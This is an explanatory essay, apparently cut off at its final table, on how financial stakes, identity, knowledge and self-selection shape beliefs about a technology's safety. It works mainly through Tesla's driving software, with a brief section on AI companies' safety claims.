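# How identity and financial investment shape belief about a technology's safety

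## What counts as a stake, an identity and a belief about safety

People who own, build or identify with a technology often judge it safer than outsiders do. This matters because the people with the most to gain from a product are often also the people who know it best, and everyone else has to decide how much to believe them.

Pollsters have asked both Tesla owners and the general public about Tesla's driver-assistance software. In 2019 Bloomberg surveyed 5,000 owners of Tesla's Model 3, and more than 90 percent said that Autopilot, the simpler of two systems Tesla has offered, made them safer, as Business Insider reported. In 2025 the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a recurring consumer survey, described the more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, to more than 8,000 Americans. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025), 48 percent of them said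 that it should be illegal. The two surveys differ in year, system and question, so their figures are not directly comparable. But J.D. Power (2024), a market-research company, found a gap within a single study of robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver. Among people who had ridden in one, 76 percent felt confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 20 percent of people who had not.

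### Stakes

A stake is anything a person gains or loses depending on whether a technology succeeds. Shares are the simplest kind. A retail investor (a private individual who buys shares or tokens with their own money) gains when the price rises and loses when it falls. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a set price. An employee with options on 10,000 shares at $5 each makes $150,000 if the shares reach $20, and nothing if they end at $4 or at zero. A disaster therefore costs the option holder no more than a disappointing year, while a shareholder loses more the further the price falls. Staff of private companies often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

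Shares lose value as a product's prospects fall, but a salary stays the same until the fall is large enough to end the job. Employees can also lose their salary by speaking up, so a job can give them a reason to stay silent as well as to be optimistic.

Money already spent is a more psychological stake. A car's owner can't recover the purchase price by believing the car is good, but thinking badly of it brings regret, and the resale price may fall if other people come to agree. An engineer who approved a design has a reputation at stake, and so does a critic who has predicted its failure for years. Critics can also have money at stake. For example, a short seller, who bets that a company's share price will fall, profits when its product turns out to be dangerous.

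One person may have several conflicting stakes. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, estimated that he relies on Tesla's system about 95 percent of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). His car, his earnings and his life are all at stake, and the risk to his life gives him a reason that a distant shareholder lacks to be right about the software.

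A conflict of interest is narrower than a stake. It arises when someone who is paid or trusted to make a judgement also gains from a particular verdict. A safety assessor who owns shares in the carmaker has a conflict of interest, while a car owner who praises the car to a neighbour has only a stake.

### Identity

Identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group. The groups that matter for beliefs about safety are those with a shared view of the technology, and they may be professions, followers of a brand, political camps or online communities. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of 17 Full Self-Driving users, links Tesla's active and well-organised owner communities to the company's emphasis on "self-driving" features. Such communities can become echo chambers, where people mostly see views that match their own, often by choice.

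People can have a financial stake in a technology without identifying with it, and vice versa. A pensioner whose fund holds Tesla shares may feel nothing about the company, while a teenager who doesn't own a Tesla may identify with the brand because they admire the cars. Reputation involves both identity and a stake, since someone who turns against their group's favourite product may lose standing among friends.

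### Three meanings of "it is safe"

Someone who calls a car safe may be estimating the chance of harm, for example in deaths per 100 million miles. They may also be judging that chance acceptable. Or they may be making a public statement, which a person can do while privately doubting both the estimate and the judgement.

Estimating a risk is different from judging whether it is acceptable. Two people can agree on the odds of a crash and still disagree about whether the software belongs on the road, without either distorting the facts. One may enjoy the convenience while the other is a pedestrian. Bloomberg asked whether Autopilot made owners safer, which calls for a rough estimate, whereas whether Full Self-Driving should be legal is a question about acceptability. Auto Service World's *Why consumers are pushing back on self-driving tech* reported that, in the same survey series, 60 percent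 of respondents called Full Self-Driving unsafe but only 48 percent wanted it banned. Feelings differ from both, since fear is hard to convert into a probability. The motoring organisation AAA found that six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).

An estimate of a technology's safety can look odd to outsiders and still be coherent. In Bloomberg's survey, 13 percent of owners said Autopilot had put them in a dangerous situation, and 28 percent said it had saved them from one. An owner who had both experiences could reasonably conclude that the system helps on balance.

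A safety claim is a developer's public statement that its product's risks are known and acceptably low. Tesla makes one when it writes that the safety benefits of its supervised system "are clear". The audience shapes any public statement, and the same company can describe its risks very differently when the law requires it to disclose them. A company that sells shares to the public must describe risk factors, the dangers a buyer of those shares should know about, and its lawyers have good reason to make that list long.

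### Bias and error

Error is any distance from the truth, and bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Suppose the true chance of a fault is 10 in a million. Four engineers with no stake guess 2, 6, 14 and 18, while four with shares in the product guess 4, 5, 5 and 6. The engineers without shares miss by 6 on average, but their misses cancel out to give a mean guess of 10, so they show no bias. The shareholders miss by only 5 on average, but they are biased because all their guesses are too low.

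One person's mistaken optimism is therefore weak evidence of bias. Detecting bias requires many judgements, and either a known truth or a comparison group to measure them against. The truth about safety is often unknown, which leaves only the comparison group. If owners and outsiders give different estimates on average, at least one group is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which, because outsiders can overestimate the danger.

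### How to measure a belief

Asking people whether they believe a technology is safe is a cheap way to measure belief, but respondents face no penalty for answering however they like. Some answers are therefore expressive responding, in which a person gives an answer that shows loyalty while privately believing something else.

Researchers can also pay for accuracy. In one common design, a participant states a probability p that some event will happen, and the researcher pays $10 × (1 − (p − x)²), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The participant's expected payment is highest when p is what they really believe. Suppose an owner privately puts the chance of a recall this year at 20 percent but says 5 percent. The understatement costs the owner an average of $10 × (0.20 − 0.05)², or 22.5 cents. Many people would give up that much to stand by their brand, so answers given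 for small payments are weaker evidence of belief than they seem. The method also requires an event whose outcome will be known soon, which rules out most catastrophes. And it cannot detect when people have talked themselves into a belief, because they sincerely hold it.

The remaining method is to watch what people do with their own bodies or money, such as whether they ride in the car or sell their shares. People risk more by acting than by talking, but belief about safety is only one of several causes of what they do. An employee may keep shares for tax reasons or because no sale is available. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at Berkeley whom TechSpot quotes, asks whether people automate driving for safety or for convenience. A driver who wants a rest may switch on software that they think is slightly more dangerous than their own driving.

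Surveys that ask people how they behave fall between asking what they believe and watching what they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, surveyed regular users of three driving-assistance systems about their behavior. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 percent of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three groups used their own systems regularly, so having a system cannot explain the differences between them.

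### Why safety leaves room for wishes

Stakes have more room to influence beliefs about safety because safety is harder to measure than a car's top speed. Serious harm is rare, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

If a car has a constant chance p of causing a death in any given mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is tiny. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the p that makes this chance 5 percent. That gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. With no disasters in n operations, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only risks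 above 3 percent.

For a car with 100 million miles and no deaths, the upper limit is 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimated the United States rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. So a record of no deaths over that distance is compatible with a car nearly three times as deadly as the average driver. A car as deadly as the average driver would finish 100 million miles without a death about one time in three, since e^(−1.1) is 0.33.

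Showing a death rate below the 2025 rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 273 million miles without a death, or about 431 million miles if one death occurs. The rate to beat also changes. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the regulator's estimate for January to June 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, although the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than that year's full figure.

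In their 2016 RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover the required distance sooner but would not reduce it. More common harms require less driving to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate.

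One objection is that this arithmetic ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. In a post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list rightly points out that no one would build such a vehicle without many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the first mile. The contributor adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

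A prior belief is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and it strongly affects their conclusions about rare harms. Suppose a car's true rate must be either 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. Driving 100 million miles without a death is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate. After seeing that record, an owner who was 90 percent sure of the lower rate should be 98 percent sure, and a sceptic who started at 20 percent should be at 53 percent. Both have handled the evidence correctly, but they still disagree about whether to ride in the car. Using priors designed to carry no information does not necessarily resolve the disagreement, because such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

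What people wish were true can influence their choice of comparison as well as their prior belief. Kalra and Paddock's human death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Excluding them lowers the human rate and so raises the standard the machine must meet. Tesla prefers to compare its software with manually driven Teslas, and calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". But drivers choose when to switch the software on, so the miles driven with and without it may differ in difficulty. A letter to the regulator, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), cited a Reuters investigation and said that Tesla "appears to have used misleading and incomplete safety statistics". The letter also complained of gaps in the regulator's own data. The manufacturer holds much of the evidence that would settle the matter.

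### Safety claims about AI

Outsiders have a similar problem when they assess frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. These companies make their safety claims mainly in two kinds of document. A system card, or model card, accompanies a new model and describes the safeguards the company added and the tests it ran, such as whether the model deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities would call for which precautions.

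The company holds the model, the training records, the usage logs and the full test results, and it decides how much of this to publish. Outside evaluators and government institutes test some models before release, generally with access that the company grants. The gravest harms that people fear from AI have never happened, and there is no agreed measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, so even the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on their rate.

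### Three explanations

People close to a technology often call it safer, and one possible explanation is that their stake or identity distorts what they believe. This would happen through motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. When the aim is to keep one's beliefs in line with one's group, psychologists call it identity-protective cognition.

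A rival explanation is that insiders know more, trust the makers more, and that many bought or joined because they already believed the technology was safe. This last process, in which the belief causes the stake, is called self-selection.

It is also possible that insiders see the dangers as clearly as anyone and do not say so.

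## The view that stakes and identity distort belief

Psychologists who hold this view think that an honest, intelligent person with a stake in a product can study the evidence at length, try to be fair, and still end up too sure that the product is safe. The classic statement of the view, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), argues that wanting a particular conclusion, like wanting to be accurate, affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. People who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they usually give the conclusion up if they can't.

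### How a wish affects the handling of evidence

The process may start with the question a person asks. A car owner who hopes the software is safe asks "Is it safe?", and people who check a claim tend to look for cases that fit it, even when they don't want it to be true. The owner therefore remembers the day the car braked for a cyclist before the day it drifted out of its lane. In an experiment by Kunda and two colleagues, students who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour faster than students who had learned that extraversion was desirable. The effect had limits, since extraverts in every condition still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

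People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda gave readers an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. Men and women presumably held similar prior beliefs about caffeine, so those beliefs probably don't explain the result. In a later experiment, readers listed fewer strengths in a caffeine study's methods if the study threatened their own habits. These readers still rated its strong points above its weak ones, so they had read it carefully but judged it more harshly anyway.

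People can also reach the conclusion they want by ending their search early. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this "freezing". In his account, people consider the possibilities in much the same order whatever they want, but their wishes affect where they stop. Suppose a faulty part passes a test half the time, and an engineer allows up to three attempts, stopping at the first pass. The part will pass seven times out of eight without the engineer falsifying anything. Kunda thought freezing was only a partial explanation, because a motivated person may also search for longer. Someone who wants to reject a study but finds no fault in its method can go on to ask whether the researcher is incompetent or the results are weak.

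Thinking harder therefore does not reliably reduce bias. Kunda suspected that people for whom being wrong would have serious consequences might put more effort into justifying what they want to believe, though she noted that nobody had seriously tested this. She also reported that telling people to be objective did not make them fairer to research they disliked, but the bias disappeared when they considered how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite.

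Kunda admitted that most of her evidence for biased memory search was indirect and that the case was "by no means ironclad". Many of the studies she reviewed compared groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, that may already have held different beliefs. She answered that the few researchers who tried to rule this out got similar results.

### When dissent costs more than error

Identity can have the same effect as money. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes identity-protective cognition, in which people weigh new evidence according to their group's position rather than their own prior beliefs, as they do in confirmation bias. He explains it by comparison with Bayes's rule, under which people multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a crash report is three times as likely to appear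 if a car is unsafe. An owner who was 90 percent sure that the car was safe should move from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An owner who gives the report no weight because fellow owners dismiss it stays at 90 percent.

Kahan has argued elsewhere that this can be rational for the individual. One citizen's opinion about burying nuclear waste has almost no effect on what happens to the waste. If the opinion has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing policy, and the wrong policy would cost that citizen $100,000, the error costs an average of one cent. Disagreeing with friends, clients or a congregation can do the citizen far more harm. Anyone who wants both a sound policy and a place in the group therefore has good reason to put their effort into defending the group's view.

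Survey answers about nuclear waste fit this argument. In *Skepticism Motivated*, the philosophers Carter and McKenna report that 37 percent of people on the American political right thought most scientists agreed that safe burial methods exist, compared with 20 percent on the left. A US National Academy of Sciences report had described such a consensus. But the same gap would appear if the two sides simply read different newspapers.

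One objection is that people are penalized for dissent only when others hear it, so a doubter could stay silent or lie without changing their belief. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, cite one possible answer, that people who are convinced of something are better at convincing others. This may be true, but it makes sincere belief and expressive responding hard for observers to tell apart.

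Kahan's argument is much weaker for someone who bears the risk personally. A driver who watches the road less because other owners trust the software might raise their yearly chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. If we value the driver's life at $10 million, that mistake costs $1,000 a year, compared with a cent for the citizen's. Bénabou and Tirole accordingly expect more distortion where being wrong does the individual little harm. But people do not always follow their incentives. Kunda warned that those who play down early symptoms of skin cancer "may literally pay with their lives".

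The argument also changes for people with authority, whose individual errors can affect the outcome. An engineer who mistakenly approves a design may still lose little personally if strangers would suffer most of the harm. Reasoning that is rational for each citizen can also be bad for all of them, because a public that reasons this way will choose worse policies.

### Workers who come to believe the job is safe

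In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described how people could persuade themselves that a danger they face is not real. They drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, such as "I am sensible" and "I took a dangerous job". In their model, as FEE, a free-market foundation, summarises it, workers accept a hazardous job because it pays more, then come to believe it is not hazardous, and so do not buy safety equipment when they could. Econlib, an economics website, describes these workers as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational.

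A simplified example shows how this could benefit a worker. Suppose a job carries a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost the worker $200,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. No protection exists in the first year, but in the second, equipment that removes the risk goes on sale for $1,500. A worker who believes the true figure would pay $3,000 a year to be free of the fear it causes, and that amount falls in proportion to the risk they believe in. The worker settles on a belief in the first year and keeps it. The table leaves out the first year's accident risk because it is the same whatever the worker believes.

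| Believed yearly risk | Fear in year one | Cost in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (the truth) | $3,000 | $1,500 for equipment | $4,500 |
| 0.3 percent | $900 | $1,500 for equipment | $2,400 |
| Zero | $0 | $2,000 in expected accident costs | $2,000 |

At 0.3 percent, the worker is only just willing to buy the equipment, because it seems to save $600 in accidents and $900 in fear. Believing in a smaller risk would bring some fear and no protection. With these numbers, complete denial is the cheapest choice, even though it leaves the worker without equipment that is worth more than it costs. If an accident cost twice as much, or if the fear cost less than $1,000 a year, the worker would do better to stay just worried enough to buy the equipment.

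Akerlof and Dickens saw this as an argument for safety laws. If a law made the equipment compulsory in the second year, the worker could ignore the danger in the first year and still be protected afterwards, for a total of $1,500.

Real workers seem to know more about the risks of their jobs than the workers in the model. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which those in industries with higher injury rates were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. Even in the safest industries, 24 percent did. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* describes a rival process, in which workers take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the pay does not make up for them. This evidence counts against widespread, complete denial, but it does not rule out a milder kind, since workers who all believed the risk was half its true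 level would still rank the industries correctly.

### Beliefs as things people value

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers choose their beliefs, which few people could do openly. Bénabou and Tirole describe a more gradual process. They treat beliefs as both goods that people consume and assets they invest in. A hopeful belief feels better than a grim one, and it can be useful, since a founder who expects success may work harder. When bad news arrives, a person can accept it and make better decisions but live with the dread, or discount it and feel better for a while but suffer from their mistakes later. They can also avoid the news, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. Someone who knows they tend to discount bad news will trust good news a little less, but can't fully reconstruct what they have ignored.

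According to this theory, the more people hold of something that they cannot sell and that would lose value if bad news were true, the more reason they have to deceive themselves about the news. An engineer whose shares are locked up until the next tender offer therefore has a stronger motive to discount a safety warning than a colleague who has already sold. After discounting it, the engineer may take on more shares, which strengthens the motive. By the same reasoning, a short seller has a motive to discount evidence that the technology is safe.

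People may be protecting their self-image more than their hopes of profit. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, found that investors shielded from most of their losses became more optimistic when someone else would bear those losses. The researchers attribute this to self-image rather than wishful thinking.

### Shared denial in organisations

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models when colleagues make denial more attractive and when they make it less so. In the model, everyone in an organisation receives the same warning about a project. Each person either accepts it and stops work or dismisses it and carries on, and feels hope or dread until the outcome is known. Nobody has private information, so people have no reason to copy colleagues in the belief that they know more.

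Suppose that 60 percent of what each employee gains or loses from the project depends on what colleagues do. If the warning is true, the project is worth −10 to each employee when everyone carries on. An employee who accepts the warning and stops expects to lose nothing if colleagues also stop, but 6 if they carry on. The colleagues' denial makes the truth more painful, so the employee is more tempted to deny it too. Now suppose that the project would still be worth +2 if the warning were true. Colleagues who carry on then bring the employee 1.2, which makes the bad news easier to accept. Denial therefore encourages more denial when it harms other people and discourages it when it helps them, a principle Bénabou calls "mutually assured delusion".

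He also derived a condition under which the same organisation could settle into either realism or collective denial:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the probability that the news is good, θ_H and θ_L are the project's values after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of each person's fate that depends on colleagues. If q is 80 percent, the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the share is 60 percent, then the left side is 4 and the right side is 6. Both outcomes are then stable for some strengths of hope and dread. With a share of 30 percent, the right side would be 3, and each strength of feeling would lead to only one outcome.

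In this model, the ventures most prone to shared denial have a new and complex technology, the potential for profit, and a small chance of disaster. Their staff cannot easily leave or sell their stakes. Staff also tend to take their beliefs from executives, because executives' decisions affect staff far more than staff's own decisions affect executives.

Bénabou noted that Enron's employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its shares until the last day. People who privately expected a collapse would probably have sold, so these holdings suggest sincere belief, though inertia and loyalty could also explain them. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole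 firm or market, and that the evidence came from case studies and official investigations.

### Predictions and possible refutations

These theories make several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- A stake that people receive by chance should move their estimates in its favour, and more so if they receive it before they read the evidence. If estimates stay the same, the stake has not caused the belief.
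- Larger stakes, and stakes that are harder to sell, should produce more distortion among people who began with the same beliefs.
- Groups should disagree about evidence on a brand-new technology once a position on it becomes a mark of membership, even if nobody had an opinion beforehand. Kahan notes that confirmation bias alone does not predict this.
- Disagreement should shrink as evidence becomes clearer, so owners and outsiders should differ less over a car's top speed than over its safety.
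- Colleagues' denial should encourage a person's own denial in ventures where persistence harms everyone, and discourage it where persistence helps.

The effect of expertise is harder to predict. Carter and McKenna describe research in which politically knowledgeable people skewed their judgements more towards their existing views, perhaps because they were better at finding flaws in arguments they disliked. They also cite evidence that experts do not do this within their own fields. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* mentions other studies in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. The disagreement matters for technology companies because their engineers are both experts and shareholders.

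Some common observations are weak evidence for the view. An owner who still trusts a car after reading about a crash may have already been confident that it was safe, or may have heard the same argument many times. Researchers therefore need to measure how much weight people give to new evidence, and whether that weight changes when only the stake or the group's position changes.

The view is least clear about how personal danger affects belief. Bénabou and Tirole expect people to distort their beliefs less when errors have worse consequences for them, while Kunda suspected that worse consequences could make people work harder to justify a comforting belief. If supporters of the view accept either result as confirmation, no finding about drivers who risk their own lives could refute it.

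## The view that knowledge, trust and self-selection explain the difference

If insiders and outsiders differ in what they know, whom they trust and what they believed to begin with, even perfect reasoners in their positions would disagree about a technology's safety. Disagreement between the two groups would then be weak evidence about anyone's motives.

### One report, two readers

Suppose an engineer at a carmaker puts the chance that its driving software is safe at 90 percent, while a resident of a city where the cars operate puts it at 30 percent. Both read an incident report that is three times as likely to appear if the software is unsafe. Under Bayes's rule, the engineer's estimate should fall to 75 percent, like the car owner's in the earlier example. The resident's odds of safety should fall from 3:7 to 1:7, or 12.5 percent. The gap between them grows from 60 points to 62.5, although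 both reasoned correctly. Both also gave the report the same weight, though the engineer may look stubborn for moving 15 points when the resident moved 17.5. If similar reports keep coming, the gap will eventually close. After three reports in all, the engineer should be at 25 percent and the resident at about 2 percent.

The gap grows much faster if only one of them trusts the source. Suppose an honest author would publish such a report 60 percent of the time if the software is unsafe and 20 percent of the time if it is safe, while a short seller would publish it 60 percent of the time either way. If the engineer is 90 percent sure the author is a short seller, the report is only 1.07 times as likely if the software is unsafe as if it is safe. The engineer's confidence that the software is safe falls from 90 to 89 percent. The resident, who trusts the author, still drops to 12.5 percent,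 which leaves them 77 points apart.

People can also reasonably lose trust in a source because of what it reports. If the engineer and the resident both first thought the author was equally likely to be honest or a short seller, the engineer should now think there is a 29 percent chance that the author is honest, and the resident a 44 percent chance. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, defend this kind of inference. When a report contradicts much of what someone knows, it may be more likely that the source is unreliable.

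Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that researchers often can't tell motivated reasoners from people who care only about accuracy. Two people who care only about accuracy may respond differently to the same scientific report because they trust scientists to different degrees. Even someone who moves in the opposite direction from a message may be reasoning well, if they think the speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests. Druckman and McGrath conclude that the evidence on climate change doesn't show how common motivated reasoning is, but they don't claim it is rare. The reason for someone's doubt matters when trying to persuade them, because a more credible messenger should help if they distrust the source, but may achieve nothing if they want to keep their belief.

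### Why the usual experiments don't isolate motive

Psychologists have tried to separate motive from other influences by changing one detail of the evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs. In the outcome-switching design, participants read about a study with the same methods, but the result suits some participants' side and not others'. In the party-cue design, everyone reads the same information, but some learn that their own side endorses it and others that the opposing side does.

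Random assignment makes groups of car owners alike before they read anything, but it can't make motive the only thing that differs afterwards. Suppose researchers tell some owners that a crash study found their car's driving software halves crashes, and tell others that it found the software doubles them. Owners who read the unwelcome version criticise the methods more. They may be protecting their car, or they may have sound reasons to believe the software is safe and therefore to suspect a mistake in the study. If the researchers instead attribute the same claim to either a Tesla engineer or a short seller, they change how much owners should trust it as well as how much they want to.

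Ratings of evidence may also be a poor measure of belief. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) revisits Kunda's caffeine experiment, in which the women who judged the research most harshly still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk in response to it.

Some studies that measure prior beliefs find less sign of political motive. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, proposes a design to separate motivated reasoning from truth-seeking use of Bayes's rule. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that researchers must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. An experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* came closer by randomly assigning people to "Team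 Spain" or "Team Greece". Each team more readily accepted statements that flattered its country. Differences in earlier knowledge can't explain that result, so the critics' objection to the usual designs does not show that motive has no effect.

### Optimists join and worriers leave

Someone who thinks a car is dangerous is unlikely to buy it, and an engineer who thinks a company is reckless may turn down its job offer. This self-selection could explain J.D. Power's finding that robotaxi riders were much more confident than other people, since nervous people have less reason to try one.

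Self-selection can make a group overconfident even when its members' estimates are unbiased. Suppose two carmakers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a serious accident this year. Engineers estimate each chance separately, and are equally likely to arrive at 85 or 95 percent. An engineer with offers from both joins whichever looks safer, or picks at random if they look the same. Three times out of four, at least one company gets the higher estimate, so engineers rate the company they join at 92.5 percent on average. With three offers, the figure rises to almost 94 percent.

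In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) showed that rational people with different prior beliefs tend to overrate the options they choose. They try to choose the option most likely to succeed, so they more often choose one they have overrated than one they have underrated. He showed that the same process leads them to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside causes, which can look like vanity. Their errors lean in one direction, so they are biased, but their wishes did not cause the bias. An outsider should still discount their confidence.

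Resignations can raise the average confidence at a company even when every employee has become less confident. Suppose that five engineers are 90 percent confident in their company's software and five are 30 percent confident, for an average of 60 percent. An incident report lowers these figures to 75 and 12.5 percent, and the five less confident engineers then resign. The average among those who remain is 75 percent, 15 points higher than before the report.

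Self-selection also applies to critics. People who join a campaign against a technology probably feared it already, so a survey of its members would not show that campaigning made them afraid.

### What a stake can teach

Having a stake also gives people a reason to learn about the technology. Suppose a few evenings of reading would give a shareholder a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a 20 percent loss. The reading would be worth $1,000 to someone with $50,000 in the company, but only $2 to someone with $100. Employees also see test results, near misses and repair logs that outsiders do not. An engineer who has watched a system pass thousands of tests has good reason to be less alarmed by one failure than someone who has only read about the failure in a newspaper.

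But this argument predicts that insiders will judge safety more accurately, not that they will be more confident in it. People who know a dangerous product well should worry about it more than outsiders do. If insiders were more confident even about products that later proved dangerous, their extra knowledge could not explain that confidence.

### When staff bet on their own company

Researchers can use internal prediction markets to test what insiders know and whether they are too optimistic. Employees trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a product launching on time. If a contract that would pay 1 unit trades at 0.70, the implied chance of the event is about 70 percent.

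Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and paper. Cowgill had worked at Google and helped create its markets, so he had a personal stake. At Ford, the mean squared error of the staff's weekly sales forecasts (the average of their squared misses) was 25 percent lower than that of the company's expert. The sample was small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. At Google and Koch, market prices were also more accurate than the estimates of the experts who had helped design the contracts.

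Google's staff were nevertheless too optimistic about Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) examined trades by 1,463 people between 2005 and 2007 and found that outcomes good for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the better one for Google traded at 46 percent on average but paid off about 20 percent of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period. The optimism concerned matters that employees largely controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and did not appear in their forecasts of demand for Google's products.

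Koch's markets showed almost no bias, but they covered outside events such as commodity prices and elections, so they did not test whether staff were optimistic about Koch.

Evidence from Google partly supports the idea that having a stake makes people better informed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that software engineers with longer service at the company's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more profitable trades. But people working on a project, who presumably knew most about it, were more likely to bet on good news about it, as were their friends. New hires also tended to be optimistic. This fits the idea that optimists take the jobs, but most of the new hires had come straight from university and may have mistaken targets for forecasts, since Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet only 65 percent of the time. If the main influence had been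 worried staff leaving, longer-serving employees should have been more optimistic than newer ones.

Share prices suggest that knowledge did not fully explain the difference. Cowgill and colleagues found that when Google's shares rose by 2 percent, the overpricing of good news grew by 4.4 points the next day, then the effect faded. Real news about a project should have had a more lasting effect on its price. The researchers later attributed the pattern to company-wide mood swings.

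Some traders may have feigned optimism to impress managers. Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, so a team member could have bet that a project would launch on time for the sake of appearances. Doing so would have risked little money, since prizes came to only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. But traders did not always bet to please managers. Google failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive it wanted, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail. Another executive joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing".

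The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. Traders learned within three months whether each forecast was right. An engineer who underestimates the chance of a rare disaster may work for decades without learning of the error.

### Where prior beliefs come from

Supporters of the distortion view can accept the arithmetic and still ask how the engineer came to be 90 percent confident. Suppose an owner starts out 50 percent confident that the technology is safe, then sees three favourable reports and three unfavourable ones. Each favourable report should triple the odds, and each unfavourable one should divide them by three, so a fair reader would finish at 50 percent. If the owner dismisses two of the unfavourable reports because they are unwelcome, the odds end at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A researcher who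 then measures the owner's prior belief and presents a seventh report, also unfavourable, may see the owner move correctly to 75 percent. The researcher would find no motivated reasoning, although it produced all of the owner's extra confidence.

Bago and colleagues accept that political identity may shape prior beliefs, but point out that family, experience and judgements about whom to trust do too. If the effect of identity disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, they consider the result consistent with motivated reasoning but not positive evidence of it, because prior beliefs could also explain it.

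Trust raises the same problem, but it is easier to check. If a carmaker has to correct its figures, an owner who trusted them because they had been accurate should trust them less, while one who trusted them because they were welcome may find an excuse for the correction.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several observations would help to separate this view from the view that stakes and identity distort belief.

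| Observation | Knowledge, trust and self-selection predict | Distortion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before and after buying or joining | Future insiders are already more confident | Confidence rises after they gain a stake, without new evidence |
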